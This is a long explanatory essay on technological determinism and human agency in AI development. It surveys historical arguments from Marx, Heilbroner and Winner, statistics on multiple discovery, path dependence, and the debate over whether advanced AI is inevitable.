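# Technological determinism and human agency in the development of AI

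## What does technological determinism claim?

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society independently of human choice, or both. Economists, sociologists and historians have argued over it since the nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument, because many people who build AI, regulate it or worry about their jobs talk as though nobody could alter its arrival or its effects. Hardly any scholar accepts the label "determinist", and critics mostly use it to dismiss others. But the label covers several distinct claims, some much stronger than others. These claims matter because they bear on human agency, the capacity of people, alone or through institutions, to change whether, when or in what form they build and use a technology.

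An insurance company might install a language model to draft letters to claimants and, within a year, halve the department that used to write them. An observer could describe this as "AI is changing work" or as "firms are using AI to change work", and both would be true. Only the second mentions anyone who could have acted differently, so it leads readers to ask why the managers cut staff rather than answer claims faster, and whether the letter-writers had a say. But if every insurer that keeps its letter-writers loses customers to cheaper rivals, the managers had less freedom than the second description implies, and the first leaves out little.

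People with no AI to sell also use the first way of talking. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video lecture that the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders does not use the word "determinism", but his title names AI as what could wipe out the working class and does not mention employers.

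### Two claims that people run together

One claim, the autonomy claim, is that each invention opens the way to the next, and the wishes of inventors, governments and the public make little difference to the path technology takes. The inevitability claim, that somebody will build a particular technology whatever anyone decides, applies the autonomy claim to a single case.

The other claim, which we can call the impact claim, is that the technology a society uses determines how that society works, including who gives orders and who has a job, whatever its members would prefer.

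One can accept the autonomy claim and reject the impact claim, or the reverse. An engineer may believe that cheap computing and the abundance of text on the internet made large language models unavoidable, but that labour law, unions and prices will determine whether those models replace clerks or help them. The United States chose to build the atomic bomb, at great expense and in wartime, and might have chosen otherwise, but one can still make the strong impact claim that any state with such a bomb, democratic or not, must keep it under a strict chain of command.

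Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other, but people discussing AI often conflate the two. For example, someone might show that several laboratories were close to the same breakthrough, which bears on autonomy, and then describe the resulting job losses as equally unavoidable. The second claim is about impact and needs its own support.

### From the hand-mill to the computer

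In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". This is the most quoted sentence in the debate over technological determinism, and the historian Merritt Roe Smith, in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), dates the modern debate from it. Marxists have mostly denied that Marx was a determinist. His example is also doubtful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of centralised water-mills, where they could collect their dues more easily. If Bloch is right, the lords already had power and used it to promote the mill that suited them.

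Two later writers did much to shape the modern form of the idea. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, whom many credit with coining the term, made an impact claim in *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904), arguing that machine work changes how people think. He claimed that workers who tend machines learn to reason in terms of cause and effect and lose their respect for conventions such as the natural right to property. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul put more emphasis on autonomy in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, in administration or advertising as much as in engineering. Ellul thought that once one method is measurably the best, people have no choice left to make and merely record the result.

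The most careful defence is still a short paper, *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967). He took Marx's sentence literally and asked what would have to be true for it to hold. He began with autonomy, proposing that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", so that a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests a common frontier of knowledge. Technology makes few leaps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. And informed people can predict technology's general direction some decades ahead, though not the timetable.

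He saw two constraints behind these. The first is knowledge, which accumulates gradually and limits what an age can build. The second is material skill. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam well enough, but they struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and nobody could turn the steam engine from a single machine into a technology until a metal-working industry existed. Many other industries also have to change at the same time, which takes specialised labour and a large stock of capital.

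This is a good argument that some technologies must precede others, but a weaker one that development can follow only a single avenue. Steam power needs metal-working, so metal-working had to come earlier. This does not show that a society with metal-working must go on to develop steam power, or that nothing else could have come next. Heilbroner knew of no empirical study of the question and said that his evidence fell short of proof. He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production.

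Heilbroner was more cautious still about technology's impact on society. He argued that a technology needs a particular kind of labour force. The steam-mill needed operatives who came to the factory and kept its schedule, whereas the hand-mill went with craftsmen who worked at home at varying hours. Technologies also differ in the supervision they need. But these needs don't determine who owns the factory, since the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He also cited the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who warned against engineers' claim that the typewriter brought women into offices, because women came to work in Japanese offices with typewriters playing almost no part.

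Heilbroner settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences the organisation of work but has much less influence on politics. His conclusion most relevant to AI is that determinism is a problem of a particular period, one in which market economies have released the forces of technical change while the agencies that might guide them are "still rudimentary". On that reading, technology determines history to the extent that people have not built the means to control it, so the degree of determinism can change.

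### What people are doing when they sound determinist

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in the collection that Smith edited, found three different accounts under the one name.

In what he called the normative account, technology comes to look autonomous when a society starts judging it by efficiency or productivity instead of by political and ethical standards. A hospital manager might say, "We have to use the diagnostic model, because it is faster and cheaper." In the much stronger nomological account (from the Greek for "law"), the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one course of development, and society has to adapt to it. An AI version would be "With these chips and these algorithms, human-level AI comes next, and our institutions will have to rearrange themselves around it." The start-up Mechanize has argued something close to this in print. The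 unintended consequences account starts from people's failure to foresee the effects of technology, as in "Nobody who built chatbots meant to end the take-home essay, but they did."

Bimber was right that only the nomological account deserves to be called determinism. If efficiency rules because people have let it, the cause is their norms, which they can revise. Unintended consequences show that nobody controlled the outcome, but they don't show that it was bound to happen. An effect that nobody could foresee is weak evidence that technology follows a fixed path. The other two accounts still describe real losses of agency, but they leave open a remedy that the nomological account rules out.

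Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, begins her chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) by asking why people outside the field still believed in determinism after her colleagues had refuted it many times. While Bimber classified theories, Wyatt distinguished four ways people use the idea.

| Use | What the speaker is doing | An AI sentence |
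|---|---|---|
| Justificatory | Excusing a decision by pointing to technology | "AI has left us no choice but to close the support centre." |
| Descriptive | Identifying determinist beliefs in other people, usually in order to reject them | "Ministers talk about AI as if it were weather." |
| Methodological | Starting an explanation of social change from the technology available at the time | "To see why translators' fees fell, look first at what the models could do that year." |
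| Normative | Warning that technical systems have outgrown political control | "So many agencies depend on these models that no parliament could switch them off." |

The four uses call for different replies. The sentence about translators, like Heilbroner's essay, is a research strategy, to be judged by whether it leads to any findings. The normative warning may be correct, and people who give it are usually asking for more control, not claiming that control is impossible. The justificatory use deserves the most suspicion because the speaker gains from being believed. But a self-serving claim can still be true, and the employer who is closing the support centre may really have no choice, so the reply is to ask what the alternatives cost.

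### The case of the bicycle

The main reply to determinism is social shaping, the view that interests, institutions and culture influence which designs win and what they do. In its best-known case study, Pinch and Bijker (1984, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*) set out to replace the usual history of the bicycle, in which the high-wheeled penny-farthing leads by sensible steps to the modern bicycle and every other design is a failed side-branch.

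Their method begins with "relevant social groups", which are sets of people who attach the same meaning to an object. A feature of a machine counts as a problem only if it is a problem for one of these groups. The riders of the high-wheeler were, in a phrase they quote, "young men of means and nerve", and they wanted sport. Women were not supposed to ride it and used tricycles instead, until manufacturers saw a market and began to adapt the lower "safety" bicycle for them. Anti-cyclists threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into the wheels. Each group had its own problems with the machine, and each problem had several possible solutions, so for years many designs existed side by side and none was accepted as the standard bicycle.

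The air-filled tyre shows how such a contest can end. John Dunlop and others offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting riders did not mind vibration, many engineers disliked the tyre and much of the public found it ugly. Opposition faded when the tyre turned out to be fast and racers, who cared about speed, adopted it. Pinch and Bijker call this closure, the point at which the groups stop arguing and one design becomes the obvious choice. According to Paul Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to stabilise.

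The study shows that hindsight misleads. A design that looks like the natural winner had rivals, and it won partly because of who was buying and what they wanted. This is real but limited evidence against the autonomy claim in its nomological form. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, later disputed parts of the history. And the air tyre prevailed because it was faster, which was a result of physics rather than negotiation between social groups. The same episode could be described as the better technology winning once people had tested it.

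The larger gap concerns power. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman argue that the approach needs an account of social structure, because some groups have more power than others and some are excluded altogether. This matters a good deal for AI. The letter-writers at the insurance company attached a definite meaning to the new model, but they did not buy or design it, so a study that followed only the groups that influenced the design would miss them.

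### Can a machine carry politics?

The political theorist Langdon Winner agreed that interests shape technology, and he rejected what he called naive determinism. But he objected that stopping there treats the machines themselves as unimportant. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980), Winner argued that a technical object can itself embody an arrangement of power in two ways.

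A design sometimes settles a dispute in a community. Winner's example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, the official who built them, made them too low for buses. According to Winner, he did so to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach.

The evidence for this example is weak. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in Robert Caro's biography of Moses, one of them with a planner who had measured the bridges almost half a century after the event. Buses and lorries were banned from parkways across the United States, with a single exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even if he had wanted to. Other roads also led to the beaches. Joerges shows that the bridges do not prove that anyone built prejudice into their design,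 though he does not present Moses as a democrat.

Winner's argument still holds without that case, because he had better ones. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines, at an estimated cost of $500,000, into his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had replaced the skilled men who had organised the union, which was his aim, so efficiency cannot explain the purchase.

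The mechanical tomato harvester is an even more instructive example because nobody meant any harm by it. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine and bred tougher tomatoes to withstand it. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but its price was more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The machine's size and price caused these losses, and both reflected decades in which public agricultural research had tended to serve big growers. Research with small farms in mind might have produced a different harvester, so the case supports the impact claim less than it appears to.

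Winner's other kind of case is the technology that is political by its nature. Here he distinguished technologies that *require* a certain social arrangement from those that are only *compatible* with one. The atom bomb requires a closed and rigid chain of command, while solar power, according to its advocates, suits local democracy without guaranteeing it. People regularly present compatibility as requirement. Large managerial hierarchies ran the railways, but Winner left open whether railways could have run in some other way. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is presently developed by a few very rich companies. The cost of training clearly favours such companies, but it does not establish that frontier AI requires private ownership or secrecy.

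### Both sides can be right at different distances

The two camps seem to contradict each other. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that it is no longer acceptable to deduce social consequences from a technology that supposedly follows a unique track. He thus rejects both the autonomy claim and the impact claim. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, are more conciliatory and treat technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum.

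The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a more useful proposal than a continuum, because it addresses when to expect determinist findings and when to expect constructivist ones. He proposes that each can hold under certain conditions, and that the most important condition is the scale of analysis. A close study of the bicycle over nineteen years shows stone-throwers, racing men and a tyre that nearly failed, whereas a study of all the industrial countries over two centuries shows nearly every one of them acquiring cheap mechanical transport, with the quarrels no longer visible. *Dilemmas of Determinism* uses the same difference in scale to explain a long-running academic split, in which philosophers of technology tended to see a compelling force in history and historians took great pains to deny it. Heilbroner expected the growth of knowledge to run in parallel across civilisations only in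 "broad outlines", not in "inner detail".

Details do not always stop mattering at large scale, so the appeal to scale proves little without a mechanism that explains why they would. Dafoe suggests economic and military competition. Winner observed that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and that they have less as equipment, investment and habit build up around the early decisions. This is close to what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum. An accident at the start can then last for generations and look inevitable from a distance. There is also only one history of the world, so anyone who says its large pattern was inevitable has no other history to compare it with.

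A pattern that holds over a century is of limited practical use to a government deciding what to do in the next five years. The long view also leaves out details that affect how people live and work.

### Whether, when and in what form

The question "Is AI inevitable?" involves several kinds of choice. Winner distinguished two: the "yes or no" decision to develop and adopt a technology, and the decisions about its design that remain if the answer is yes. Timing is a third, because a society that cannot prevent a technology may still be able to delay it.

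The inevitability claim is about *whether* anyone builds a technology. Winner gives the supersonic airliner and the antiballistic missile as examples of real yes-or-no disputes. For AI, the equivalent question is whether anyone will train a system that can do, say, all of a scientist's work.

Even for a convinced determinist, when a technology arrives is a separate question, because Heilbroner's fixed sequence has no dates. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Manufacture from interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Timing matters because a technology that arrives ten years later does so under different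 laws and governments, and people have had ten more years to prepare.

The evidence for choice is strongest on the question of *in what form* a technology arrives. Heilbroner quotes Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying as a sign that inventions come in clusters and not at random, but the count also shows how many designs can serve one purpose. Winner cites the historian David Noble on two systems for automating machine tools, record/playback and numerical control, which had similar basic components but different consequences for the balance of power between managers and machinists. The insurance company had options of this kind. It could have bought a model that drafts letters for clerks to correct, or waited until a regulator had tested one, while still believing that such models were coming.

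## Do inventions arrive on their own schedule?

Heilbroner admitted that he could not prove that inventions follow a fixed sequence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, are far more confident. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. In their view, people can slow the stream with barriers, by banning one technology or promoting another, but it will still reach the valley floor.

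This is the autonomy claim in its strongest form. Barnett and colleagues apply it to AI that fully replaces workers, which they expect somebody to build whether or not Mechanize does. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they have a reason to want people to believe the claim, though that does not make it wrong.

Their central image is the "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which a player must acquire one technology before the next becomes available. For example, nobody could invent the telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. They think people discover this tree rather than design it. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes one writer's attempt to draw the real tree by placing every major invention on a timeline and linking those that are connected, such as the revolver and the film camera. Such a chart records how inventions did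 develop, but readers can't tell from it whether the film camera needed the revolver or could have developed from some other mechanism.

Inventions depend on earlier inventions, but that alone would leave people a lot of freedom. Barnett and colleagues also observe that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same invention soon after it becomes possible, and that societies that have had no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.

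Different people have sometimes produced similar inventions at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. For AI, one estimate based on Nvidia's revenue is that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

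### A century of lists

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. In *Convergence* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes a passage from it about the steamboat, which five men claimed to have invented, and the electric railway, which at least six claimed. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

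The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He collected 264 of these "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern in science, and that "singletons", discoveries made by only one person, are what need explaining. He also argued that scientists hurry into print because they fear being beaten to a discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, because it suggests that many singletons are multiples cut short by the winner's announcement. The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), arguing that two or more independent teams arrived at almost every significant invention at nearly the same time.

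Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on singletons, but Merton was more careful than they are. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition leaves a good deal of room for choice. Barnett and colleagues would answer that economic incentives draw investigators to a problem, and often they do. But governments, universities and donors also decide what people work on, and a problem that nobody funds can go unsolved for a long time.

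Merton still thought individuals mattered. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the choice between genius and social determination a "false disjunction". He saw a genius as someone who single-handedly made many discoveries that a number of lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them.

### What chance alone would produce

None of these lists can include the discoveries that people could have made but did not. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why this omission matters by imagining a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men get an apple to themselves, some reach for an apple that another man has already grabbed, and many apples remain untouched.

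If the men choose independently, the number of hands on an apple very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. When the average is *m* hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The table applies this formula to the discoveries that are possible in a given period, for three values of *m*.

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
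|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If the number of people who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, two or more people make 26% of the possible discoveries and nobody makes 37%. A historian who sees only the discoveries that were made would find that 42% of them were multiples, meaning that two or more people made them, and might well conclude that they were inevitable. But we should expect frequent multiples even from a process that misses many possible discoveries.

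The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model on the historical lists. His *Abstracts 1-199* reports that the Poisson formula predicted almost all of the variation in the frequencies collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In 1978 he concluded that individual discoveries are improbable enough for a large proportion to fail completely, and that technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". He thought luck played so large a part that the theory of the great genius was no more tenable than social determinism. A year later he compared three explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist, meaning the general state of knowledge and interest at the time.

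Price's average of one is only an illustration, but Merton's tally allows a rough check. Of his 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In a Poisson distribution with average *m*, the ratio of triples to pairs is *m*/3. Merton's figures therefore give an average of about 0.85 discoverers per possible discovery, which implies that over 40% of the possible discoveries had no discoverer. Simonton pointed out that pairs are the easiest multiples for historians to overlook, and if Merton missed some, the true average is lower.

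One weakness of the model is that it treats discoverers as isolated from one another. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the model to mathematical theorems and states this assumption openly, noting that isolation was much more common before email and that very little passed between East and West during the Cold War. But most scientists hear of a rival's success and stop, so the record understates how many people would have made the same discovery, which strengthens Merton's case.

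The formula's other weakness is that it gives every discovery the same chance of having several discoverers. With an average of 0.85, it predicts about two discoveries with five or more discoverers, but Merton's list had 17. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found this kind of long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's, in a database of protein structures and in a new sample. The new sample contained 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite in place of the earlier work those papers built on. The study counted papers as multiples when they had displaced the same predecessor.

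Li and colleagues' conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable does not follow from a long tail. A long tail suggests that a few problems attract crowds while most attract hardly anyone. For the same average number of people per problem, that leaves more discoveries unmade than in Price's orchard, because the extra people working on popular problems are not working on the others. Their sample also contains only breakthroughs that somebody published. And papers that displace the same predecessor need not be independent. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows how easily such methods overcount. Of 80 papers that a citation method had picked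 out, 64 looked like simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several publications.

None of this shows that any discovery would have been missed forever. In Price's orchard, an apple missed in one round can be picked in a later one, and after five rounds of men reaching at the same rate, fewer than 1% of the apples remain. So the chance model counts heavily against a fixed timetable or order, but hardly at all against discoveries eventually being made, as long as people keep trying.

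### Which discoveries have a backup

The rate of independent discovery can suggest how long the world would have waited if a particular inventor had given up. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, draws on studies that count all the work in a field instead of collecting famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% had already been beaten to the result of their current project, from which Clancy estimates that this happens to about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a common database, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. Among American patent applications, the figure was at most about 0.02%.

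Clancy uses these rates to make a rough estimate. If a scientist abandons a year-long project, and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else will publish the same result, the probability that nobody has done so after twenty years is still 54–67%. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant, though it may well rise as related knowledge grows.

The yearly chance of discovery is also much higher for ideas that look important in advance. Biologists can predict fairly well which protein structures will attract citations, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10% instead of 2–3%, the probability of a twenty-year wait falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of technical knowledge is robust, but the branches and twigs are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance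 people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

This distinction supports Barnett and colleagues' view of AI's future more than their view of its past. The value of a more capable model is now obvious, and many firms and several states are trying to build one, so if one laboratory drops a line of research, there is a good chance that another will pursue it. Ten years ago the value was less obvious. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a non-profit organisation with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not think that ChatGPT would succeed. Drago, who has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that builds AI to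 assist individuals, believes that such choices brought general AI forward by decades. That number is a guess, but the choices are hard to explain by incentives alone.

### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues' second observation is that societies that developed apart came up with similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been separate from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids around central plazas, currency, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the similar camera-like eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, evolved separately. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

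The list is impressive, and separate peoples did invent farming, writing and the state several times. But here too the pattern depends on how broadly each invention is defined. "Currency", for example, covers both Spanish silver and the cacao beans that the Aztecs used as small change.

Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, used them as pack animals instead of harnessing them.

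A determinist can fairly reply that the Mesoamericans had a weaker incentive than the Spanish to use wheeled vehicles, because a handcart is worth much less than an ox-cart, particularly on steep ground. The example still shows that invention and adoption are different, though "inevitable" can refer to either. Kelly observes on his website, The Technium, that almost any invention is inevitable in the trivial sense that some tinkerer will eventually build it, but that people widely adopt only a few. The Mesoamericans built wheels but did not widely adopt them. For AI, only adoption matters much, because a system that can do an accountant's job has little effect on accountants while it remains a demonstration.

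Drago gives other examples that bear on the timing of inventions. A Greek geared device from the second century BC that tracked the heavens had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. People in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the bureaucratic state, and instead coordinated their affairs in other ways.

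Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected examples of divergent technological paths. In *No True Scotland*, he objects to dismissing such cases as curiosities from societies that were not properly technological. If a civilisation counts as technological only when it has monumental architecture, roads and a standing army, then the finding that all technological civilisations have these things is circular. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is open to this charge. Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America, had no writing, and the builders of Silbury Hill in England raised a mound comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza while living near subsistence. The surviving record is also biased. In the second century AD the Kushan rulers built wooden towers at Peshawar at least 400 feet high, taller than almost anything in Rome, but fires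 started by lightning later destroyed them completely.

Maas is right that nobody should discard these cases in advance, but it is less clear how much they prove about AI. Heilbroner, who tied determinism to market economies, later wrote that historians can say more about the path of technical change in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. If he was right, a society without competitive markets can depart from the usual path in ways that companies buying Nvidia's chips cannot. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they cannot yet say which earlier choices mattered to it.

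More recent separations avoid this difficulty, and Clancy describes two. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides received each other's journals more than a year late, and the share of their citations that went to enemy work fell 85% from its prewar level. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups' subjects grew further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American mathematicians largely neglected whole fields that their Soviet colleagues built up around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold. The mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Hall and Héroult, by contrast, belonged to the same scientific world and had learned the same chemistry, so their finding the same process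 is weaker evidence for a universal tree than it looks.

### Accidents that last

The lists of multiples concern who makes a discovery. Path dependence, the idea that where a process starts has a large effect on where it ends, is a different challenge to the tech tree. The economist W. Brian Arthur published its best-known model in 1989.

Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A by ten points and half prefer B by ten points, but each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value, perhaps because more people can repair it. At first everyone buys their favourite, and the lead passes back and forth. Eventually one technology gets more than ten buyers ahead, and from then on even people who would have preferred the other one choose the leader. We can be certain that one technology will take the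 market, but we can't predict which. If A wins, people may never learn that B would have become better with equal investment.

Arthur's examples included the light-water reactor, which came to dominate American nuclear power after the navy had developed it for submarines. Scholars dispute how often the worse technology wins. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was only poor evidence for a keyboard better than QWERTY, the most famous case. Their criticism does less to weaken the claim that accidents can decide which technology wins, because that can happen even when the winner is no worse than the loser.

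The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea in AI can win because it suits the chips and software of the day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the main ingredients of today's deep neural networks, but ordinary processors did the arithmetic slowly and much of the field preferred other methods. Neural networks became dominant after 2012, when researchers had learned to run them on graphics chips. These chips had been developed for video games but happened to be good at doing many simple multiplications at once. Chip makers then began designing hardware for neural networks, which made it harder to pursue ideas that needed a different kind of arithmetic.

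As Maas remarks, this was not really a permanent lock-in, and a determinist can fairly say that neural networks won in the end. But they won about two decades late, and nobody knows what the losing methods would have achieved with chips designed for them.

Hooker's history also weakens the inference from computing power to GPT-4. Gamers paid for the early chips, and many later buyers had already committed to neural networks, so people's choices set the pace at which the supply of chips grew. The calculation treats that pace as independent of anyone's decisions about AI. The two-year gap is also a single measurement, taken from a model that somebody built. Showing that inventions follow soon after they become possible would require a list of things that had become possible, including those that nobody made.

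In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks path dependence is probably strong, because inventions combine earlier ones in more ways than anyone could explore and an early lead tends to grow. But perhaps only a small share of those combinations is useful, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He therefore expects policy to have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but expects the major ones to turn up eventually in some form.

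### Can anyone test "eventually"?

Barnett and colleagues could accept most of this. They grant that people can delay a technology and that its details vary with local circumstances. They could point out that the Mexicans did get carts and neural networks did prevail, even if the path was indirect.

Keller, a self-described "technodeterminist", replies in *Water Above the Ocean* that plenty of water is nowhere near the valley floor. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and the Amish still live as they choose in the middle of a modern economy. Keller also argues that the way an inevitable outcome comes about can make an enormous difference to the people who live through it. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

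Drago makes a more fundamental complaint, that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that any missing technology has not arrived *yet*, and that any technology people did without was not decisive. This complaint is fair against the claim about the whole course of civilisation, which has no dates. Barnett and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This claim is testable in principle, but a test requires judging the size of the advantage before the outcome is known, and they judge it afterwards. They also change the timescale to suit the case. They count the two years between the chips and GPT-4 as support, but treat a generation without human cloning as weak evidence against them because cloning would take decades or centuries to pay off. That may be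 true of cloning, but a critic could not have known in advance how long to wait.

A testable version of technological determinism would have to include a deadline and describe the technology in some detail. "Machines will do more office work" is too vague to be wrong. A testable forecast would be "Within fifteen years of the necessary chips going on sale, firms in at least two countries will sell a system that does an accountant's whole job." If such forecasts kept coming true for technologies that people had tried to stop, the determinists would have a strong case.

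History may allow a partial test sooner. Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an equivalent there. If most did, it would seem that important discoveries tend to be made even when two scientific communities have little contact. If few did, then even important discoveries depend on who is working and on what.

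## How do competition and past investment narrow choice?

Anyone who believes a technology will eventually arrive whatever people want has to explain what overrides their wishes. Barnett and colleagues answer that incentives do, but people often resist incentives, and the desire to be rich or safe does not by itself explain why whole societies end up with the same machines. Allan Dafoe, who proposed that determinist patterns appear mainly at large scales, has offered the best explanation of why they would appear at all, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. It requires only rivals who can take each other's territory, customers or independence, not a mysterious force in technology.

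### Survival of the better armed

Dafoe's argument has much the same structure as Darwin's. It begins with variation among societies, which differ in their tools and in how they organise work, war and trade, for reasons that include climate, religion and accident. These societies then compete, by fighting or by selling to the same buyers. Those whose technology and institutions give them more power tend to expand, while the others shrink, copy them or disappear. Eventually the surviving societies have similar technology, although nobody planned this and many people may have opposed it.

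A threatened society can also adopt its rivals' methods before it loses a war. Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. In 1853, American warships entered the bay near the capital to demand that the country open its ports. Within twenty years Japan had a new government, a conscript army and a railway. The Japanese chose these changes themselves, but they had reason to fear what would happen without them.

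Competition favours technologies that make a society more powerful, sometimes at the expense of its members' welfare. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers could outnumber foragers and push them out. People who preferred foraging could continue only until farmers wanted their land.

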